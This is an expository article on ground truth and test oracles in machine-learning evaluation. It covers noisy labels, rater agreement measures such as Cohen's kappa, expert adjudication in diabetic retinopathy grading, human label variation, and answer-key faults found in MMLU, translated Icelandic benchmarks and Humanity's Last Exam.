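# Ground truth for machine-learning evaluation, and testing models that have no exact specification

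## What ground truth is and why learned models lack an exact specification

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question put to a machine-learning model, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Evaluators usually judge a model by running it on many questions and counting how often its outputs match recorded answers. Those answers come from doctors, crowd workers, instruments, programs and other models, all of which make mistakes. For some tasks, nobody has recorded an answer. Research on evaluating models under these conditions draws on statistics, psychological testing and software engineering, where researchers have studied the same problem since the late 1970s.

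A sorting routine can be tested against an exact specification. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on machine-checked proof, gives the whole rule for correctness in one line: the output list must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input list, meaning the same items with none lost or added. Without the permutation requirement, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass. Anyone can use the rule to check the routine's output for any list, including one that nobody has sorted before. A reader who completes the chapter's exercises also proves that the routine obeys the rule for every possible list.

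A model that reads radiology scans for cancer has no rule that determines the right output for each scan. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) describes the model's inputs as an image and some patient data, and its output as yes or no, but cannot specify which output is right. Neither the stated goal, "Detect whether there is cancer in the image", nor a collection of example scans with past diagnoses gives a tester the right output for the next scan. The rule is missing because developers use machine learning for tasks whose rules are unknown or too complicated to state.

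### Ground truth, references and oracles

Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For example, a patient either has cancer or does not, whatever the medical record says. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), define it as an imaginary judge that always gives the right answer, and add that outside trivial cases nobody can know what the judge would answer. An evaluator has only a reference, which is the recorded answer or procedure that an evaluation treats as correct. A radiologist's note reading "benign" is a reference, and it may be wrong. Machine-learning papers commonly call the recorded labels "ground truth", which makes it easy to forget that the labels can differ from the correct answers.

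A test oracle is any mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. The term goes back to William Howden's work of 1978. The sorting rule, a file of stored answers, and a doctor looking at the screen are all test oracles. Barr and colleagues write the oracle as a function D, which maps a record, a, of a program's inputs and behaviour to true or false, and compare it with the ground truth G. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning everything it accepts is right. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle accepts some wrong behaviour, and an incomplete one rejects some right behaviour. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the first mistake a miss and the second a false alarm, and therefore treats oracles as fallible aids to a decision.

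The oracle problem is the lack of an affordable and reliable test oracle. Without one, the only way to check an output is to redo the system's work, by hand or by expensive judgement, according to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026).

Writers on testing had generally assumed that a tester can tell whether an output is right. Elaine Weyuker's classic paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), calls a program non-testable when there is no oracle, meaning no way to check its output, or when working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Her examples include programs that people write to learn an answer they do not have, and programs that produce more output than anyone could check. Testers can still run simplified inputs whose answers they know, although the complicated inputs are often the ones that go wrong. They can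 also reject plainly implausible results or use a pseudo-oracle, a second system built for the same task. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, notes that people sometimes count learned models as non-testable because developers build them to answer questions that nobody has answered before.

### The labelled dataset as an oracle

In supervised learning, the most widely used kind of machine learning, one could say that no oracle problem arises while developers train and score a model. They fit the model to examples that carry the desired output, called a label. They keep some labelled examples out of training and use them later as a test set, so every test item comes with its answer. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, point out that this is unusual. Tests for ordinary software may be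 written after the program and by someone who had no part in writing it, but a supervised model cannot exist without its oracle data.

They object that labels are themselves judgements. A script can catch encoding faults in a dataset, but it takes a person to recognise labels that are wrong or inconsistent, or categories that do not fit the purpose. A model that fits the labels perfectly will reproduce their faults, so a tester who used to ask whether an output was correct now has to ask whether the label was. This matters for debugging because, as Seca (2021) notes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, a learning algorithm can be free of bugs and still produce unwanted behaviour.

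Liem and Panichella looked for such faults in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that crowd workers labelled. The version they used assigns each image exactly one of 1,000 categories. They ran four well-known vision models on its 50,000 validation images. Each model included the official label among its five best guesses for more than 90 percent of the images, but all four models missed it on 2,269 images, or 4.5 percent.

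To sort these failures, they computed the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to category i. Entropy is zero when a model gives all the probability to one category and about 10 bits when it spreads the probability evenly over all 1,000. High entropy in all four models suggested that the picture showed no clear object. In one case, the standard cropping step had cut a kneepad out of the frame and left a white patch. Low entropy together with agreement between the models suggested that the label was wrong. For example, all four models gave nearly all the probability to "baseball" for a picture labelled "bucket". Some categories also overlapped, and the four models confused "laptop" and "notebook" a total of 114 times.

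The 4.5 percent is the share of images whose labels may be wrong, not a measured error rate. Liem and Panichella illustrated the kinds of fault with individual images and did not relabel the whole set. Four models that learned from the same photographs can also share a mistake, so their agreement against a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. The automatic search for synonymous categories also needed a human reader, since it paired "cock" with "hammer", which mean the same thing only on a gun. Still, the bucket and the kneepad are enough to support the argument, because a model that gave the official answer for the white patch would score higher without being any better at recognizing objects.

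### Why an approximate model is harder to test

A tester who finds that a sorting routine has left one list out of order has found a defect. One misread scan is not enough to establish a defect in a model, because any model for a hard task will sometimes be wrong, and its developers accept this from the start. Here, a defect means a repairable fault in the data, the code or the underlying libraries, and an expected error means a wrong output of the kind that even a soundly built model produces. Usage varies. Zhang and colleagues define an "ML bug" as any imperfection that makes actual and required conditions differ, while Kästner advises against speaking of model bugs at all. On either usage, the requirement normally concerns a rate, so evidence about whether a model meets it has to come from many outputs.

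The number of labelled scans needed to detect a defect can be calculated. Suppose a model should be right on 95 percent of scans. Over 200 scans it will make 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 13 errors could easily be due to chance. A defect that lowered accuracy to 93 percent would produce 14 on average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly 800 correctly labelled scans. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A useless model can also have high accuracy. If one screened patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no" is right 99.95 percent of the time but misses every case.

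Bugs in training code are hard to see for a related reason. A fault in ordinary code often stops the program or produces visibly wrong output. If a training script mislabels 5% of the images, training still finishes and the model still gives sensible answers, though a few more of them are wrong. The developers see a slightly weaker model and have no independent figure for how good it should have been. Zhang and colleagues add that the data, the learning program and the underlying framework typically combine to cause low accuracy, so developers cannot locate the fault from the score alone.

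Problems in the software around a trained model can also make the model seem weaker. In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's language model, Claude, was giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the three faults the company eventually found: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. According to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in its products. None of these problems was a training bug, but from outside they were just as hard to distinguish from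 a weaker model.

Testing is also harder because language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can yield different outputs on different runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, as often "distributional rather than point-valued". Several answers may be equally acceptable, and a test may pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the system. The failure may come from a defect, chance or something in the environment. An agent whose success rate has fallen from 90 to 70 percent will probably still pass a single run. Repeated runs can measure the rate if the tester can recognise a success, but they do not reveal the correct answer when it is unknown. Most conventional classifiers, as Kästner observes,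 return the same output every time, so running the scan model again does not help determine whether the patient has cancer.

A model's accuracy depends on the population of inputs it is tested on. A correct sorting routine is correct on every list, whereas a cancer model that does well on one hospital's patients and equipment may do much worse at another. Kästner retells a well-known case in which models learned to use the scanner's identification number, which was embedded in every image. Staff used mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, who were more likely to have cancer, so the number helped to predict the label and would also raise accuracy on a test set from the same hospital.

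### Where references come from

In a 1981 passage reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden listed tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal requirements as forms that an oracle can take. References for learned models come from a somewhat different set of sources.

| Source | Example | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Whether a patient with a "clear" scan develops cancer within two years | Slow to arrive, and some patients drop out of sight |
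| Physical measurement | A laser rangefinder's reading, against a model's estimate of distance from a photograph | Instrument error |
| Human judgement | A crowd worker's label for an ImageNet photograph | Mistakes and disagreement |
| Executable test | An automatic check of the system's state after an agent finishes, as in the benchmarks τ-bench and OSWorld that Huo and colleagues cite | The check may cover only part of the task |
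| Formal proof | The machine-checked theorem in *Insertion Sort* | The theorem may state the wrong property |
| Another model | A language model's prediction of what a program should return | It may share the tested system's mistakes |

Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer, 17.1 percent on a language model as judge and 13.0 percent on human ratings. Their sample ends in 2024, and the share using model judges has probably risen since.

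*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) provides some evidence on references written by models. It reviews 83 studies in which language models produced the checks for software tests. In 44 studies, researchers saw a model assert behaviour that the software does not have. Researchers also reported checks too loose to catch faults in 38 studies and checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour in 11. These counts reflect how often researchers reported each failure, which may not match how often it happens.

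### Correct answers to the wrong question

A reference can be right on every item and still not support the conclusion that people draw from the score. The same problem occurs in ordinary software. Kästner gives the example of a function that correctly computes the next date in the Gregorian calendar for a customer who needed the Hebrew one. Psychologists call the relevant property construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. "Reasoning" is a construct because nobody can measure it directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes its criteria from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 work. Scores on different tests of one capability should converge, and the pattern of correlations should separate that capability from others.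 Only 53.4 percent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. One of their examples is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses its questions may have a faultless answer key, but a high score on it would still not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

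## Labels produced by human raters

Dataset builders define the categories, write the instructions and choose the raters before any rater sees an item. These decisions partly determine what a model's score will mean. The builders then collect judgements, combine them into one label per item, and resolve disagreements. Mistakes can enter at each step, and later steps do not always remove them.

### Categories, instructions and raters

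*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a project in which researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, which it did correctly 74 percent of the time. The researchers then grouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92 percent of the time. The second model had an easier task, so its higher accuracy does not make it the better model. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover would first have to decide whether the broader classes omit a distinction that matters.

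Merging categories can also destroy information. A widely used dataset classes mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with labels from a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones. This is sensible for foraging, but a model that correctly labels a harmless species in that group as edible is scored as wrong.

Some categories fail because raters cannot tell them apart. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes a task in which people chose the relation that a medical sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. For a sentence about a contrast agent and a disease seen in kidney patients who receive it, some chose "cause" and others "side effect". "Cause" meant that the first term always produces the condition, and "side effect" meant that it may, but most experts could not tell from the sentence which label applied.

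*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which invite raters to record their own beliefs, from prescriptive instructions, which ask raters to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A platform that wants a model to enforce its rules on insults needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find insulting needs descriptive ones. If the instructions don't make clear which kind is wanted, nobody can tell afterwards whether a rater who disagreed misapplied the rule or gave a personal opinion.

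Longer instructions do not necessarily produce better labels. Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced raters to make choices they did not think valid. One set of guidelines required raters to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital in a sentence about her going elsewhere to escape it.

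The choice of raters depends on the task. On Aroyo and Welty's medical sentences, crowd workers were right 81 percent of the time and medical experts 79 percent. The experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even where the sentence did not state them. This result applies to reading sentences literally and does not show that crowd workers can replace experts on tasks such as reading X-rays. On contested questions, the mix of raters matters as well as their skill. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) let practitioners choose the mix of raters, or "jury", whose views a toxicity model should follow, and their choices changed 14 percent of the model's decisions. Many developers now also collect labels from language models, which make errors of their own.

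### Collecting judgements and measuring agreement

A recorded label can be wrong for several reasons. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and write the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label, βⱼ is error due to the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ is error due to the rater's lasting tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is error due to a momentary slip. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mislead any rater (βⱼ). A rater without medical training may mark a true claim about vitamin D false every time (ρᵢ). A tired rater who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth may still mark that claim false once (σᵢⱼₜ).

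Asking the same rater to label an item again can reveal a slip, and asking another rater can reveal a personal tendency. Neither helps much when an item misleads everyone in the same way. Careful project teams also hide each rater's answers from the others, since a rater who has seen a colleague's label no longer provides independent evidence.

Researchers usually report how often raters agree, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. The standard measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

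κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected if each rater handed out the same number of each label at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two raters examine 100 images, agree on 90, and each call 10 positive:

| | B says positive | B says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
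| A says positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A says negative | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

By chance, both would say "positive" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would say "negative" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The 90 percent agreement comes mostly from easy negatives. Of the 15 images that at least one rater called positive, the raters agreed on only 5. If each had called 50 images positive and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. This makes kappas hard to compare between datasets where the condition is common and datasets where it is rare.

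Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, because its formula doesn't include the correct answer. Two raters who mistake the same specks of dust for lesions can have a kappa of 1 even though both are wrong. Agreement can also understate accuracy. If two raters are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no items and make mistakes independently, they are both right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on only 68 percent. A perfect model would agree with each of them on 80 percent. The rate of agreement between raters is therefore not a ceiling on a model's accuracy, although researchers often treat it as one.

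### Majority vote

The usual way to combine several judgements is to take the most common one. If three raters are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, or 94.2 percent with five such raters.

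This gain depends on the raters making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that all raters give the same wrong label to 10 percent of the images and make independent mistakes on the rest, still averaging 80 percent accuracy overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9 percent of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90 percent. Disagreement statistics don't reveal the shared errors, because the raters agree on those images.

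A simple vote also counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting made the ranking of AI systems less stable as raters differed more in reliability. Some statistical models instead infer each rater's accuracy from the labels, including the one Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) described in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*.

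### Adjudication and the case of diabetic retinopathy

In adjudication, a senior expert may decide the label of a disputed item, or the raters may discuss it until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared discussion with voting for grading diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The signs can be very small, and earlier studies had found kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 between graders.

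Three retina specialists independently graded a set of photographs, 1,813 of which were clear enough to use. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three agreed on a grade. Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists graded the same photographs separately.

By consensus, the specialists graded 210 images as moderate or worse. Before the discussion, each specialist had recognised between 74.4 and 82.1 percent of these, and a majority vote of the three would have identified 88.1 percent. The specialists identified the remaining 25 images (11.9 percent) only through discussion, and a majority vote would have labelled 22 of them as showing no disease.

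A specialist also examined the 193 images on which the majority of the ophthalmologists differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, explained 69 of them. Artifacts explained another 39, and in 33 of those the ophthalmologists had graded the disease too high. Marks on a lens recur across photographs and resemble real lesions, so they can mislead several graders at once.

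The discussion also showed that specialists were using different definitions of macular edema, a related condition. Some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, while the protocol specified one, so a vote would have combined judgments based on different definitions.

Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of their model against both references. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

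| Reference | Original model | Original model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The final model scored the same against the vote and the consensus, but scoring against the vote had made the earlier models look better than they were. The improvement from first to last was 0.034 against the vote and 0.044 against the consensus. The difference was larger for mild or worse disease. Sharper images seemed to add only about one percentage point when the researchers scored the model against the vote, whereas its AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the low-resolution images and about seven in the sharper ones, but detecting more of them does not raise a model's score if the people who made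 the labels overlooked them.

The consensus can still be wrong. The specialists reviewed only the images on which they had disagreed, so a lesion that all three missed would have stayed in the answer key as healthy and would not be counted in the 11.9 percent. The same three people supplied both the votes and the consensus, and their verdict was not checked against any other kind of eye scan. The models are now old, but the finding about references is more durable because it concerns the graders.

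Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, and the team adjudicated only 3,737 of the 1.67 million development images, about 0.22 percent. They used this trusted sample, labelled carefully enough to serve as a standard, to choose settings such as image resolution.

### Reference standards in newer medical studies

Later studies of eye disease have used different labelling procedures. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) examined 167 datasets that researchers had used to test AI products for eye images. Of these datasets, 17 percent were labelled by one grader, 26 percent by two, and 25 percent by three or more. The studies did not specify the number of graders for the rest. They resolved disagreements between graders by methods ranging from voting to repeated review.

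*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) used the opinion of one ophthalmologist with more than fifteen years' experience as its reference. The ophthalmologist could not see the AI's output, which is a sound precaution, but one set of grades is not enough to estimate how often the grader was wrong. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, used two trained optometrists and sent only their disagreements to a senior retina specialist. This saved the specialist's time, but nobody checked for cases that both optometrists missed. Sending the specialist a random sample of the agreed cases would show how common such misses are.

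An older design accepts a grade without adjudication when the algorithm and a human grader agree on it, which can raise the measured accuracy of both. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), a study of a national screening programme, used this design with regional graders. If the algorithm and the regional grader missed the same disease, the error entered the reference and was scored as correct for both.

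### Whether disagreement is error

So far, this section has treated disagreement between raters as a sign that somebody is wrong. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes two practices that follow from this traditional view. Dataset builders either aggregate the judgements into one label or filter out the items on which raters disagree. The retinopathy study supports the traditional view in its own field, since many of the specialists' disputes disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. Filtering is harder to defend, because people will still use the model on difficult items.

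The opposing view is that some items have no single correct label, so a dataset should also record the spread of judgements. Aroyo and Welty compare two sentences that mention antibiotics and typhus. One states that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, and their raters all agreed on the relation. The other reports that, when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. This implies but does not quite state that antibiotics treat typhus, and the raters disagreed. Their disagreement is accurate information about the sentence, and a majority label would discard it. Measuring the spread takes many raters. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, it stabilised at about 15 per sentence, far more than most medical projects can afford.

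Plank calls this "human label variation" and separates it from errors such as lapses of attention. Evidence suggests that it is common. Plank cites work by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of items. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), this disagreement persisted as more people gave ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports disagreement in more than 30 percent of examples from two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, with pure error accounting for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

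Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of research on data labelling, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap". Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a human construction. Their examples show convincingly that people choose the categories and the evidence, but not that there is no underlying fact. For example, merging terrain classes changes the label on a patch of Mars without changing the rocks there.

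Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether better information would end a given disagreement. A second scan or the patient's later history might settle whether a shadow was cancer, but no further test would settle whether a joke is offensive when people who fully understand it react differently. Many tasks lie between these cases, including some that look factual. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals, in which specialists examined tissue under a microscope. Dermatologists treat this test as definitive, yet the specialists' average kappa was about 0.5. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check of whether the labels for a task behave as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones, which makes the question partly empirical.

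### How the choice changes a model's score

Suppose that 6 of 10 raters call a comment toxic. One model gives a probability of 1.0 that it is toxic and another gives 0.6. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probability and the reference, ranks them in opposite orders depending on the reference (lower is better):

| Model's probability | Error against the majority label (1.0) | Error against the share of raters (0.6) |
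|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 |

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object that matching the spread is not enough either, because a platform must either remove the comment or leave it up. They ask how many raters would agree with that decision. They first try to correct for momentary slips, using cases in which the same person rated the same item twice. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, their two ratings will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). For one group of contested comments r was 0.291, which makes p about 0.18. Correcting for slips at that rate turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

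A model for detecting toxic comments, tested on a public dataset, had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the raters' estimated usual answers. A hypothetical model that always gave the majority answer would reach only 0.734 on the second measure, so by AUC the real model was close to the limit, and most of the drop came from raters disagreeing with one another. The real model could still improve on precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, where it scored 0.51 and the hypothetical model 0.77. The hypothetical model's accuracy fell much less on tasks with clearer answers. It dropped from 100 percent to 99.7 percent for identifying the sense of a word, 91.1 percent for recognising objects in photographs, and 62.6 percent for judging the credibility of news articles.

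The correction for slips is approximate. Gordon and colleagues checked it on comments that the same people had rated at least three times, which gave a better estimate of each person's usual answer. The correction moved the measured AUC only about a third of the way towards the value based on these usual answers.

The choice of reference can also change which model ranks first. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) compared the 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 300 TikTok posts connected with a German state election. The models tied on whether a post was political, a question on which raters largely agreed. Raters often disagreed on whether a post was intolerant, and on that question the smaller model's Brier score against the spread of votes was 0.17, while the larger model's was 0.31 (lower is better). This is weak evidence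 about model size in general, because it comes from a single small dataset and the researchers estimated each model's probability from only five runs.

Lionetti and colleagues found similar reversals on skin images and chest X-rays when they replaced majority labels with the share of raters who saw a finding. Scores generally fell, and on several tasks a different model ranked first. The new rankings also changed less when the researchers resampled the raters' labels. Such scores need careful reading in medicine, because a patient either has a tumour or does not, even when only 6 of 10 doctors see one. A model that reproduces the doctors' disagreement may be no better at finding the disease. Lionetti and colleagues recommend that evaluators report both kinds of score and that dataset builders publish every rater's label, as Plank had urged three years earlier. Readers cannot recover the individual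 labels from a majority label.

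## Answer keys written by experts

Many benchmarks for language models are exams, with a list of questions and an answer key. Compilers either copy questions and answers from textbooks, past papers and quiz sites, or recruit specialists to write new ones. Either way, the reference answer to a question often comes from one person, so an evaluator has no independent judgements to compare, unlike Krause and colleagues, who had several for each retinal photograph.

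Mistakes in an answer key are harder to catch when the questions are difficult. If a problem takes a specialist two days, a proper check takes another specialist about as long, and few people may be qualified to do it. A reviewer with less time will read the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently, and can easily overlook a missing assumption in a persuasive argument. Test results are also less likely to expose the mistake, because a strong model's failure on a research-level question is unsurprising and doesn't give the evaluator the same reason to check the key as a failure on an easy one.

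### Faults in MMLU

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students collected from free online sources. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-examine 100 random questions from each subject. The experts traced questions to their original source where they could. They first asked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key named that option. The resulting set of 5,700 labelled questions, MMLU-Redux, sorts faults into five kinds:

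| Fault | Example or typical cause |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but does not include it |
| Unclear options | A parsing mistake splits one option into two |
| No correct option | The compilers cut five options to four and lost the right one |
| Several correct options | One option is a synonym of the answer in the key |
| Wrong key | The source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C |

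These faults affect a score differently. A model that knows the subject will lose the point if the key is wrong, but may get it if two options are right and it picks the one in the key. It may also get the point on an unclear question by guessing what the question meant.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions have one of the five faults. The rate varies greatly by subject and was 57 percent in virology, where about a third of the questions had a wrong key and roughly 15 percent were unclear. Many of the questions with wrong keys were simple, such as one asking for the description of a pandemic, which suggests that the compilers garbled the textbook's answers when they extracted them. More than 20 percent of the college chemistry questions were faulty, some because the extraction had turned the second line of a question into option A and dropped option D. In one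 formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is keyed as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

Other faults only become apparent when a reader checks the question's assumptions. The professional law questions are based on American law but don't mention it. For an item on how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, one reputable source supported the key and another contradicted it. The experts also disagreed at times about whether a question was faulty. Their kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology, so the 57 percent for virology is less certain than the logic figure.

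The faults also changed rankings. Among the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, rose from eighth to a tie for first in virology when they counted only the sound questions. They report a rise from 16th to first, but the 16th place comes from a longer list of models. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the ten models' scores on them ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, a difference of three questions. The result is better evidence that a faulty subject test can do little to separate good models than that any one of them knows the most virology.

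In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model that finds the right answer by reasoning should rarely match a wrong answer key. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had seen these questions, with their wrong answers, during training.

### Faults from translation

Developers who want to test a model in a smaller language often translate an English benchmark by machine. The translation keeps any errors in the original answer key and can add new ones. In an Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, the correct answer to one question should be Turkey, but the option reads *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. The other options are all countries or other political territories. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, conclude that the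 translators probably used machine translation, although Belebele's makers said they relied only on fluent experts.

Three of the researchers labelled samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks. They found no valid examples among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Less than 10 percent of a machine-translated MMLU sample was valid, but the sample had only 28 items and the raters often disagreed. They found no severely flawed examples in WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland. The figures count clumsy Icelandic as well as wrong answers. Because a model may still understand a clumsy question, they overstate the share of items that would be scored wrongly.

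### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, leading models scored around 90 percent on MMLU, and benchmark makers turned to harder questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The organisers tested each submitted question on leading language models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Human experts then reviewed the rest.

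FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, ran its agent on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some of the official answers looked wrong. It then asked experts in both fields to compare the answers and their supporting reasoning with published research, and combined the experts' judgements with AI analysis. FutureHouse concluded that 29 ± 3.7 percent of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

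Scale AI had already offered rewards to people who reported major errors. After FutureHouse published its result, Phan and colleagues reviewed a health-focused subset themselves and revised their paper. They estimated that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. The counting rule may therefore explain much of the gap between 18 percent and FutureHouse's 29 percent. Neither figure is a rate of proven errors, because dissenting experts and published papers can both be wrong.

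In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, a larger audit that covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed most from the key, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. When an item looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections that kept its original purpose, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

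| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The table does not mean that 73 percent of the keys were wrong. Many repairs changed only the written solution, which does not affect scores. The uncertain group contains items the team lacked the expertise to settle, including many in engineering and the humanities.

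One repaired item concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the larger model would accept if both were the same model. The old answer was less than 100 percent of the time, because graphics chips compute the two passes slightly differently. The new answer is exactly 100 percent, which follows from the algorithm's formula. An engineer could defend the old answer as a description of real hardware, so the repair also settles that the question is about the algorithm. A chemistry item had no correct answer because the molecular masses it gave contradicted one another.

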